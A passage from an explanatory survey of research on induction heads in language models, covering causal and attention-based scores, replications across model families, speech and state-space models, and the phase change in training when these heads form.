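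The post's author suspects that some heads do complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when the tokens are random, because repetition is then the only useful pattern. If so, a head that passes the test may usually do something else. The test may also miss heads that depend on context in other ways. A reply under the post describes an experiment that replaced the distant context seen by one head at a time with text from elsewhere. Some heads in GPT-2 Small mattered a lot for using context despite having low induction scores.

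Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) calculated the induction score for Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text, using the places in a standard dataset where a token happened to recur. The paper calls the score a "proxy metric" and notes that it misses heads that match by sound or meaning, since it counts only exact repeats. Using ordinary text also removes the protection that random tokens provided, because a head that habitually attends to "Obama" now gets credit for induction. The paper's broader lesson is that a narrow test rarely captures everything a head does. For example, a head that earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line of text also linked the pieces of long words and the two halves of years such as 1776.

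### Measuring copying by its effect

Feucht and colleagues devised a score that measures a head's effect on the prediction directly. They started with a prompt containing the same run of random tokens twice, and looked at the point in the second run where the model should copy a particular token, *r*. They then replaced the first run with different random tokens, which left nothing to copy. Finally, they ran the model on this altered prompt but substituted one head's output from the original, a technique called patching. The score is the average, over many prompts, of

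P(*r*, altered prompt with the head's original output) − P(*r*, altered prompt)

If the head carries the information needed for copying, the probability of *r* goes up even though the first copy of *r* is gone. The increase includes the effects of anything later layers do with the head's output, which the 2022 copying score does not measure.

In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, this causal score had a correlation of 0.63 with the attention score. The two were also significantly correlated in the other three models tested. Squaring 0.63 gives about 0.4, so attention accounts for roughly 40% of the variation in causal effect between heads. The attention score is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate induction heads, but a poor substitute for measuring what they do. It does take much less compute, because one forward pass scores every head by attention, whereas patching takes a separate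 run for each of Llama-2-7b's 1,024 heads on each prompt.

Patching heads one at a time gives low scores to heads that only work in combination. A high score shows that a head's output is enough to make copying more likely, but the model may not need that head if others can do the same job. Testing whether the model needs it requires ablation.

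## Replication across model families

Researchers have reported induction heads in dozens of models, but the reports differ in what they replicate. Some researchers trace the two-head circuit in other models. Others run the repeated-token test on models trained by other organisations, which identifies heads that pass but doesn't show how they work. Still others disable the heads and measure what gets worse. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others, as GPT-2's second mechanism for induction showed.

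### The two replications printed in 2022

Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment on their paper, and included two replications at the end. Adam Scherlis reported that in two-layer attention-only transformers studied at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety lab, previous-token heads reliably appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each.

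Redwood tested what these heads do by overwriting their attention patterns. Removing a head raises the loss, and Redwood measured what share of that increase it could recover by keeping the head but forcing it to follow an idealised pattern. A larger share means the pattern describes the head better. Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a pattern that attends to the first token and to the token after any exact match recovered about 65%. Real induction heads also responded to longer matches, in which [A][B][C] … [A][B] leads to [C], and adding these to the pattern raised the figure to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

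Scherlis also described how the previous-token head copied token identities into a separate subspace of the residual stream, and how the induction head's QK matrix translated them back to compare them with the current token. This is the same circuit that Elhage and colleagues found. A different group was studying these models, but they were still toy models.

Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, replicated the behaviour. He applied the 2022 criterion to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, and found "potential induction heads", mostly from the middle layers onwards. He gave GPT2-XL the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* twice, and in head 20 of layer 21, virtually every token in the second copy attended to the token after its match in the first. Anthropic had not trained either model, so the behaviour could not be a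 quirk of Anthropic's code or data. But Lieberum did not trace the circuit or remove any heads.

### What the simple account leaves out

Redwood Research later tested how much of an induction head's behavior the two-head circuit explains, using the method introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*. Researchers replace the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, then check whether the model still behaves the same way.

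*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests explanations of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The model has eight heads per layer, and two of its heads are induction heads. The researchers looked only at places in web text where the current token was one for which induction tends to help. Feeding the two induction heads an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers then restored the real text only through the inputs allowed under a given explanation, and measured how much of the 0.053 rise this removed.

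| Explanation | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-head circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adding the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also letting queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also letting four first-layer heads attend as they normally do | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treating three of those four as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

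The simple circuit does worst on queries. It assumes that an induction head searches using the current token alone, but this model's heads also used the two tokens before it. Their queries depended on first-layer heads too, three of which tended to attend to every copy of the current token. The last row recovers slightly less than the row above it, but makes a more specific claim about what those three heads contribute. (The post's introduction gives 89% for the refined account, which matches none of its listed results.)

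The 35% looks worse than it is because three partial errors compound (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36). It also doesn't contradict the earlier 65%, because that experiment fixed where the head attended, whereas this one restricted the information that determined where it attended. When Redwood described the test to some of the 2022 paper's authors, they guessed the result roughly right, so they evidently didn't think the simple account was complete.

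The link between the two heads held up, since keys built only from a strict previous-token signal still recovered 79%. But other factors also matter, even in a two-layer model.

### The circuit in off-the-shelf models

Confirming the wiring in models with MLPs took longer. Merullo and colleagues had found the 2021 composition score too noisy to use in GPT-2 Small. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used the same score but calculated its chance level. If the directions a head writes to were rotated at random, the squared score would average exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, so a typical chance score is about 0.036. Wang also derived how much the squared score varies by chance for each pair of heads, and ranked the pairs by how far they exceeded this variation.

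Wang used model weights to map the links between attention heads in seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The strongest links included the known induction circuits, although Wang had not specified which circuits to look for. This replicates the earlier finding, but Wang acknowledges that the weights show only which heads could communicate, not how much they do so on a given text.

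### The behaviour in other families

Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* is the widest survey, covering about 40 open models. These include several series of small models that Nanda trained himself, so the results are not 40 independent confirmations. The survey also sets no threshold for classifying a head as an induction head, so it gives no count of them.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, reports scores for eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Each model's best head scored between 0.869 (Pythia-70M) and 0.978 (Pythia-160M), while a random head would score about 0.011. He presents this as confirmation of earlier work.

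A method that doesn't score heads gives the same answer. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, gave models 64 random tokens twice, slightly shrank the vector of one token, and recorded which later positions changed. Besides the altered position itself, the strongest response came 63 positions later, one before the token's second copy, where an induction mechanism would be predicting that token. Luick found this in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, models from three companies. The signal built up smoothly in GPT-2-XL but reversed several times in Llama's early layers. In Gemma, attention layers and MLPs contributed about equally to the signal, so a survey of attention heads may describe only part of how a large model does induction.

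Induction heads have also been found in a model with a different attention mechanism. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a small model with multi-head latent attention, which computes keys and values from one compressed vector to save memory. Five of its 192 heads qualified as induction heads, all in layer 12. The paper suggests that the shared vector forces them into the same layer, but five heads in one model are weak evidence for that.

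### Whether other models depend on these heads

Saldaña Ulloa also removed the top induction head from each model and compared the damage to copying with the damage from removing each of 24 random heads. The effect was 9.6 standard deviations above the random average in OPT-125M, 4.3 in Pythia-160M and 2.1 in Pythia-410M. The lowest possible p-value with 24 comparisons was 0.04, and all three models reached it. In the GPT-2 family, the effect was weak or not significant.

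Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much damage as removing the head, or more. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP is much larger than a single head, so removing it may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to copying. Still, the result fits Luick's for Gemma, and Saldaña Ulloa concludes only that induction circuits are causally involved, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

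The weak result in GPT-2 probably reflects redundancy. Wang grouped a model's heads by how strongly their weights connect them. One group contained all five of the model's induction heads and some other heads, including two that copy names. Removing the group destroyed 94.7% of the model's copying. Wang also used the map of these connections to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and deleting it destroyed 82–96% of induction in six models. Neither experiment isolates the induction heads, but both show that a model can rely heavily on a mechanism that doesn't depend on any one head.

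Larger models show the same effect when researchers remove more heads. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) removed the top 1, 10, 50 and 100 induction heads from Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. In 13 of the 16 cases, this lowered the probability of the token that had followed the earlier copy more than removing random heads did. The evidence is fairly weak because the median difference was only about 0.000035 and the cases overlap, since the top 100 heads include the top 50.

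*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found a much bigger effect by removing every induction head. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on the paper's synthetic sequences, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did far worse than with its heads intact. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

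The dependence on induction heads also varies with how a model is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers. Removing a large enough share of the induction heads made the token-loss difference fall further in the last two models than in the ordinary one.

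### Speech

Speech is a harder test, because the heads have to match sounds or link sounds to text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, which represents both text and short slices of audio as tokens. The model was given one or more sentences with recordings and had to speak a new sentence. The researchers ranked heads by prefix matching, once on speech tokens and once on text tokens, and took the top 50 from each ranking. The two top-50 lists shared 25 heads, leaving 25 specific to speech and 25 to text.

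Setting the outputs of the top 50 heads for either speech or text to zero caused a large drop in performance, while removing random heads caused a small one. Removing only the 25 speech-specific heads did about as much damage as removing a top 50, and removing the 25 text-specific heads did less. Removing 50 heads that attended strongly to non-matching tokens slightly improved performance. So induction heads play a causal role in speech too, but they didn't arise independently here, because SpiritLM started as Llama-2-7B, a text model, and was then trained further on speech and text. Pouw and colleagues found that the original Llama had higher prefix-matching scores, so the extra training may have weakened the heads.

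Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, tested heads that had never been trained on speech. Their systems connect a frozen speech encoder to a frozen text model through a small network, which is the only part that is trained. This network turns audio into vectors that the text model processes like a prompt before generating the transcript. The audio serves as the first copy of the sentence and the transcript as the second, so an induction head can look up the next word in the audio.

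The researchers found the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on random text and kept those heads from attending to the audio. The table gives the percentage of words wrong, with ranges over three training runs of the small network.

| Text model | Nothing blocked | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
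| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so the effect isn't due to depth. Some of the gap between models may be due to size, since ten heads make up about 5% of Gemma's total and less than 2% of the others'.

The same paper shows that a large effect from removing one head doesn't prove that the model needs that head's output. Blocking one head in Llama raised the error rate to 45–56%, far above the rate from blocking ten induction heads. But blocking it together with a partner in the same layer brought the rate down to 3.8–7.2%. The two heads had been partly cancelling each other's output, so most of the damage came from leaving the partner unopposed.

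### Models without attention heads

State-space models such as Mamba process text by updating a fixed-size memory one token at a time. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't contain a literal induction head, but it can still run the same algorithm, which needs one step to combine each token with its predecessor and another to look up the combination.

*Towards Universality* (2024) traced an induction circuit in Mamba. A short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, replaces the previous-token head, and the model reads the result from its memory at later tokens. Mamba stores the information one position later than necessary, which the paper could not explain. The convolution resembles the mixing of neighbouring keys that let Olsson and colleagues' one-layer transformers form induction heads.

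*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) suggests a looser match. It studied small models trained on associative recall, in which the model sees key-value pairs and must return the value for a given key. Transformers solved this by induction, as did Based, an architecture that uses a form of attention that needs less compute. Mamba at first seemed to retrieve values directly in a single layer. Closer analysis showed that its convolution moved information about the key, but only one trained model moved it to the value, as induction normally would. The others moved information about both the key and the value to the following key. The paper counts this as induction because it still has two stages, so whether these models use induction depends on how broadly the term is defined.

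A third study, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), found that Mamba's internal states are similar at matching points in a repeated sequence, but that it needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. The similar states show that Mamba represents the repetition, but not that it copies. None of the three studies establishes how induction works in large hybrid models, which alternate attention and state-space layers and could use either type for it.

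### What makes two circuits the same

The Mamba dispute is partly about what "the same circuit" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five senses. Circuits in two models can match in:

- function, if their parts meet the same functional definition
- development, if they form at similar points in training
- position, if they sit in the same layer or at a similar relative depth
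- relations, if their parts interact with other parts in the same way
- configuration, if they occupy corresponding regions of the space of possible weights.

Trott treats similar function as the minimum requirement for a finding to carry over between models. Most of the surveys above test function only through attention. Redwood's replication and Wang's map also test how components interact. Mamba may match transformers in function, and partly in how its components interact, even though it shares none of their parts.

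He argues that induction heads match on the first four. The case for position is weaker than he suggests, because Olsson and colleagues, whom he cites, found induction heads in the last layer of small attention-only models, mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- and six-layer models with MLPs, and mostly before the halfway point in models with 24 and 40 layers. A match in relations is also guaranteed only if "induction head" means part of the two-head circuit, and the behavioural test doesn't establish that a head is part of that circuit.

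Trott's own experiment covers previous-token heads. He used nine versions of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Versions of the same size differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. He ran each model on English stories at 16 points in training and recorded the highest average attention that any head gave to the previous token.

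Strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A curve based on the training step alone explained 95% of the variation across all 36 models. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the attention developed slightly earlier and more steeply, and peaked higher.

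Positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others, and the layer varied even more across model sizes. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not. He measured only attention, so the experiment doesn't show what the heads contribute to predictions or whether induction heads use their output.

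### What nobody has checked

Few developers release models trained from several seeds, or copies saved during training, so nobody can repeat Trott's experiment on most models. The public models are also not a representative sample, because companies choose which models to release and many releases are built on others, as SpiritLM is on Llama.

The full circuit also has not been traced in large models. Wang's map shows direct links between heads, but in 2026 Barez and colleagues still described the two-head circuit as sufficient only in the two-layer model and said the mechanism becomes more complex with more layers and MLPs.

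The biggest gap is in closed frontier models. There appears to be no systematic public survey of induction heads in them, though Anthropic has published some results for its own models. Other companies' transformers probably have induction heads too, since open ones so often do, but the open models studied are mostly much smaller. Their results are also little evidence of how much the closed models depend on induction heads.

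## The abrupt change during training

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads form in a short window near the start of training rather than strengthening steadily throughout, and that the token-loss difference jumps in the same window. They called this a phase change and compared it to ice melting. Trott later found something similar for previous-token heads, which form at a predictable point in Pythia's training.

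### The evidence from 34 models

Anthropic trained each of the 34 models once. All were decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Some were small, with one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Others were conventional language models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few had a modified attention mechanism. The researchers saved snapshots of each model during training and took the same kinds of measurements on each.

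In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, then stayed at that level for the rest of training. More than 75% of the final difference formed in this window, which for the large models came 1–2% of the way through training.

That range doesn't fit every model. According to the paper, the small models went through their phase change at about 1–3 billion tokens. The web version now reads "13 billion", but it is evidently missing a dash, because these models trained on only about 10 billion tokens in total.

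Three other changes coincided with the jump. Some heads' prefix-matching scores rose sharply. The training loss showed a small bump, a stretch where it fell more steeply than before or after. The models' predictions also began to change in a different way. To see this, the researchers recorded each snapshot's loss on each of the same 10,000 tokens, treated each list of losses as a point, and plotted the points along the two directions in which they varied most. Each model's snapshots traced a path that turned abruptly during the window. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

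The bump is surprising because training loss averages over so many tokens. When a model learns arithmetic, for example, the effect on the average is far too small to see. The change in this window must have affected predictions across a large share of ordinary text.

Olsson and colleagues checked several ways the jump could be an artefact. It didn't depend on their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the change, loss largely stopped improving about 50 tokens into a text, and afterwards it kept falling well beyond that. Small models trained only on internet books went through the same change. The training schedule is less clear-cut, because the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in the small models was still ramping up until 1.5 billion tokens, which falls inside the window of the change. But the one-layer models followed the same schedule without making the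 jump, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence for abruptness is much better in small models than in large ones. The researchers had 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each large one, saved each time the number of training steps doubled. For most of the large models, the snapshots nearest the window fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside it. A gradual change over a few billion tokens would have looked much the same. The researchers acknowledged that coincidences are less surprising with so few points. All the models trained on a given dataset also saw the same text in the same order, so they were not fully independent tests of the timing.

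After the jump, the difference between loss at the 50th token and loss at the 500th stays constant because both keep falling at the same rate. New mechanisms could therefore be contributing to the improvement at the 500th token even while the difference stays flat. Larger models gain most of their advantage over smaller ones in the first ten tokens of a text, before the measurement begins, which helps explain why models of such different sizes all end up with a difference near 0.4 nats. This measurement doesn't settle whether few-shot learning also improves at the jump.

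### Moving the jump with smeared keys

Induction heads form at the same time as the jump, but this doesn't show that they cause it. At this point in training, a transformer might learn a general ability to pass information between layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility, then tested whether making induction heads easier to form would change when the jump happened.

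They modified the attention heads so that each position's key included some of the key before it:

new key at *j* = *s* × (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) × (key at *j*−1)

Training sets a separate value of *s*, between 0 and 1, for each head. When *s* is close to 0, each position has the key of the token before it but keeps its own value. In the sequence D A B C A, B's position therefore has the key of the earlier A, so the final A matches it and the head copies B. With these "smeared keys", a single head can do what the two-head circuit does.

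If induction heads cause the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should make the jump, and deeper ones might make it sooner. If induction heads are one of several major causes, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer models did make the jump, and the two-layer models made it earlier than ordinary two-layer models trained the same way. The paper says the jump also came earlier in larger models, but the only smeared-key models it presents have one or two layers.

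This is better evidence than the coincidence in timing, because the jump moved when the researchers changed something. It also counts against the idea that the jump requires communication between layers, since it occurred in a one-layer model.

However, a smeared key, which combines two neighbouring tokens, could help any head that looks for a particular pair of words, not only induction heads. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for the jump, but rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models. Large models have many more heads, so several mechanisms that depend on combining heads could form at once, with induction heads contributing only part of the improvement. The experiment also can't rule out that other mechanisms take over later in training.

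### Why gradual learning can look sudden

Neither half of the induction circuit helps with induction until the other exists, so training does little to improve either half while the other is poor.

A small calculation shows how this produces a sudden change. Suppose a network outputs the product of three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and training should bring the product to 1. With a loss of ½(1 − *abc*)², gradient descent changes *a* at the rate

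*bc*(1 − *abc*)

If all three numbers start at 0.1, *a* rises at a rate of only about 0.01, because *b* and *c* are small. *b* and *c* rise just as slowly for the same reason. The product takes about 8.1 units of time to rise from 0.001 to 0.125, then only another 1.4 to reach 0.73, even though each number changes smoothly throughout. If *b* and *c* are instead fixed at 1, *a* rises at the rate 1 − *a*, which is fastest at the beginning. The product then reaches 0.73 after 1.2 units, with no plateau.

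In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a version of this model with vectors instead of single numbers, then looked for the same pattern in a transformer trained on labelled images rather than language. Each input contained images of two different characters from a standard handwritten set, each followed by its label, and then a query showing one of the two characters again. The model had to give the matching label. Labels were reassigned at random for every input, so memorising them didn't help.

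The researchers trained transformers with two layers and no MLPs. For a long time, accuracy stayed at about 50% because the model had narrowed the five possible labels to the two in its context but gave both equal weight. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The model also succeeded on characters and pairs of labels it hadn't seen in training.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping to find out which parts of the circuit were slowing the formation of the others. Throughout training, they replaced the output of one part with what it would produce if it already worked perfectly, and let the rest of the network learn. Gautam Reddy had studied how such circuits form in 2023 by tracking internal measures of progress, but Singh and colleagues point out that tracking shows only what changes together. With clamping, they could observe what happens to the rest of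 the network when one part no longer has to be learned.

They applied it to a model with a single head in its second layer.

| Parts working from the start | Parts left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| First-layer attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar phase change |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching and copying in the induction head | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 steps |
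| Copying in the induction head | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth curve |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth curve |

A clear phase change remained whenever the model had to learn at least two of three parts together: the previous-token head, the induction head's matching, and its copying. Researchers had often suggested that the interaction was between the first two, and had often thought copying was easy to learn. In the second row, supplying perfect attention to the previous token from the start made little difference to the shape of the curve, even though this attention is a common measure of progress towards an induction head.

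Separating the parts also explained why some data delayed the phase change. Adding more classes of character slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models in the same way, since there would be more tokens to copy, but they didn't test this.

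The same experiments give a reason to distrust ablation of single heads. In a trained model with eight second-layer heads, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and removing any other did almost nothing. Yet the model reached about 98% accuracy with only the strongest head active, and also with only the other seven. Models trained from the start with one second-layer head all learned the task, but later than the full model. So the extra heads sped up training even though the task didn't require them.

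This is good causal evidence about a two-layer model on an artificial task. It makes the same explanation plausible for language models but doesn't establish it. Clamping requires researchers to know the circuit in advance and to retrain the model for every comparison. Singh and colleagues used such a small model partly because academic computing resources were limited.

### Simpler solutions that get in the way

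A plateau can also occur when a cruder method already works fairly well. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it. The probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to infer them from each sequence itself.

The models first treated all symbols as equally likely, then learned to predict the most common symbols so far. Finally, they switched quite suddenly to predicting what had most often followed the current symbol. In the sequence A B A B A C A, for example, A is the most common symbol, making up four of the seven. But B followed A twice and C followed it once, so a model that uses this information gives B a probability of about two thirds and A almost none. Edelman and colleagues call the heads that do this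 statistical induction heads, because they combine all the earlier continuations instead of copying one.

They found evidence that the simpler method may delay the better one. The plateau in the character task appears to have a similar explanation, since the model had learned which labels were present but not which one to choose. However, both tasks are artificial and use far fewer symbols than a language model's vocabulary contains.

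### A theory of the copying step

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of only one part of the circuit, the copying of each token into the next position. The network it studies has one layer with a single attention head, and learns to output, at each position, the token before it. The tokens are random and independent, training supplies the correct answers directly, and the head can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. The calculations also assume that the network is infinitely wide.

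The theory is Bayesian. It calculates which attention pattern is most probable given the training data and a prior that favours small weights, but it doesn't model how the network changes during training. Lavie and colleagues show that the possible patterns can be described as mixtures of attention spread evenly over the whole sequence and attention only to the previous token.

With little data, spreading attention evenly is the better solution. The copying solution improves as the number of training sequences grows, and in the main example it overtakes even attention at about 300 sequences. Because the two are separate optima with worse patterns between them, the best solution jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition, and melting ice is an example. Without softmax, the network first learns to spread its attention evenly, then gradually shifts it towards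 the previous token. In both cases, networks trained with a standard optimiser behaved much as the theory predicted.

For softmax attention, the amount of data needed grows roughly as

*L* × (ln *L*)²

where *L* is the length of the sequence. Going from 25 tokens to 50 would therefore need about three times as many training sequences.

In this theory, the best solution changes abruptly as the amount of data varies. That doesn't directly explain the 2022 jump, which happened over time within a single training run, because a run could take a long time to reach the best solution or reach it gradually. The theory also can't fully explain the circuit, because Singh and colleagues still saw a phase change when they supplied the whole previous-token head from the start.

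Lavie and colleagues conclude, with AI safety in mind, that a capability may arrive without warning if it arrives through a first-order transition. Olsson and colleagues had similarly worried about dangerous behaviour appearing suddenly. But a sudden change in performance doesn't always mean a sudden change inside the model. In the example with three multiplied numbers, when *a*, *b* and *c* have each reached half their final value, the product is only an eighth of its final value, so someone who knew to measure them separately would see the change coming. In Lavie and colleagues' theory, the attention pattern itself jumps, so looking inside would help much less. It is unknown which of these better describes a large language model, so it is also unknown how useful it would be to monitor one during training.

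### Predicting when the heads form

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025, revised 2026) returned to real text. They trained a series of models based on GPT-2 on a billion tokens of English from the web, saving 30 snapshots of each. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters, and some had 125 or 350 million parameters. They also analysed Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters, the only public family they found with early enough snapshots. The first available snapshots of OLMo, another open family, come after 4 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have probably formed.

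The researchers varied the batch size (the number of passages the model reads before each weight update) from 4 to 512 and the context size (the length of each passage in tokens) from 4 to 2,048. For each model, they plotted how the highest prefix-matching score among its heads changed during training, fitted straight segments to the curve, and took the first bend as the point when induction heads emerged.

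Writing *B* for batch size and *C* for context size, they found that

updates before emergence = *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62)

where *T* is a constant, about 574,000. Each update involves *B* × *C* tokens, so the equation can also be written as

tokens before emergence = *T* × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

The equation gives these values for three of the settings they trained:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates before emergence | Tokens before emergence |
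|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

Larger batches and longer passages make induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. A bigger update does more than a small one, but not in proportion to the extra text. The window reported in 2022 is therefore not a fixed amount of training text. Aoyama and Wilcox had already found induction heads emerging at points ranging from 64 million to 2 billion tokens.

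Model size doesn't appear in the equation because it had no significant effect. That agrees with the 2022 observation that large and small models changed at about the same time. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, and repeating six of the settings with two more random seeds gave similar results. The models covered a 140-fold range in size and about a 4,000-fold range in tokens per update. (The paper describes these as more than three and five orders of magnitude, but they are closer to two and three and a half.)

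The equation is less accurate for the small models from 2022. With their roughly one million tokens per update and context size of 8,192, it predicts emergence at a little under 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues reported a phase change at 1–3 billion. Part of the gap may come from different measurements, since Aoyama and colleagues mark the start of the rise in prefix matching, while the 2022 window covers the jump in token-loss difference. The context is also longer than those used in the main fit, and the slow learning-rate ramp-up in 2022 could have delayed the change. So *T* is probably not a universal constant, and an accurate prediction for a new model may require a few trial runs with the same training setup.

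Artificial tasks can even give the opposite effect for context size. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) studied associative recall, where a model sees pairs of items and must complete one of them when prompted. The training time before the model left its initial plateau was

0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait almost five times as long. Extra pairs make the right item harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues think this also happens in ordinary text, but that the additional tokens per update and repetition in a longer passage usually outweigh it.

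Making induction heads emerge earlier doesn't always produce a better model. With a context size of 1,024 and a fixed amount of training text, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads emerge earlier and lowered the final loss. Beyond 64, the final loss rose.

### When no heads form

Of these models, those with a context size of 4, 8 or 16 never formed induction heads. A passage of 16 tokens seldom contains the same pair of tokens twice, so induction would rarely help predict the next token.

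To separate the effect of repetition from that of passage length, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context sizes fixed and varied the proportion of passages that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose faster and ended higher, but the point in training at which it began to rise didn't change significantly. The size of each update determined that point. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

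The researchers then generated text from the statistics of real English word pairs, which let them control repetition more precisely. They distinguished how often a token recurs in a passage (frequency) from how often it is followed by the same token as before (reliability). In the name example, frequency is how often "Mrs" comes up again and reliability is how often "Dursley" follows it. They trained 60 models with different combinations and fitted a boundary between success and failure:

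reliability needed = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

If 10% of tokens are recurrences, they have to be followed by the same token as before about 37% of the time for induction heads to form strongly. If 1% are, this rises to about 89%. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. A model trained with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 developed induction heads, but one with the two values reversed did not, even though both saw the same number of repeated pairs. This makes sense, because copying the earlier continuation is a bad strategy if it is wrong nine times out of ten.

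Repetition alone wasn't enough to produce induction heads. In fully artificial text where each token was drawn independently of the one before, no head passed the prefix-matching test, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Some of those models did show partial induction-like behaviour on other measures, so this result depends somewhat on the test. Near the boundary, induction heads were also helped by text that, like natural language, had a few very common tokens, many rare ones, and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

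Earlier research had found similar effects in image classification. In 2022, Chan and colleagues showed that transformers were more likely to learn from context when similar items appeared in clusters, when items in the same class varied, and when class membership changed. Reddy later varied the clustering continuously in an artificial classification task. Aoyama and colleagues extended this work to text prediction, but their most carefully controlled experiments used generated text and passages of only 64 tokens.

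### In-context learning that fades

A model that has learned to use its context may later stop doing so. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on artificial data that the models could predict correctly either by using the context or by relying on associations stored in their weights. The models first learned to use the context, but with further training they lost this ability and relied on their weights instead. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

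Training loss kept falling throughout, so the loss curve did not show that the model had lost an ability. The researchers note that this could matter to people who train small models for a very long time to make them cheaper to run. Biderman and colleagues cite the result as one of several that complicated the link between induction heads and in-context learning, but still call induction heads a success story for research on how models develop during training.

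In the 2022 language models, the token-loss difference showed no such decline and stayed at about 0.4 nats to the end of training. The type of data is a likely reason. In the 2023 task, a model could eventually memorise what it had been reading from the context, but ordinary text keeps introducing new names and phrases that a model can't memorise in advance. Memorisation could still replace reading from the context for tasks that appear often in training, such as translating common words. The token-loss difference could stay flat while that happened, because it averages over all kinds of text.

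## The 2022 case that induction heads drive in-context learning

The timing of the phase change was one part of Olsson and colleagues' argument that induction heads might explain most of what a language model gains from its context. They called their evidence "preliminary and indirect".

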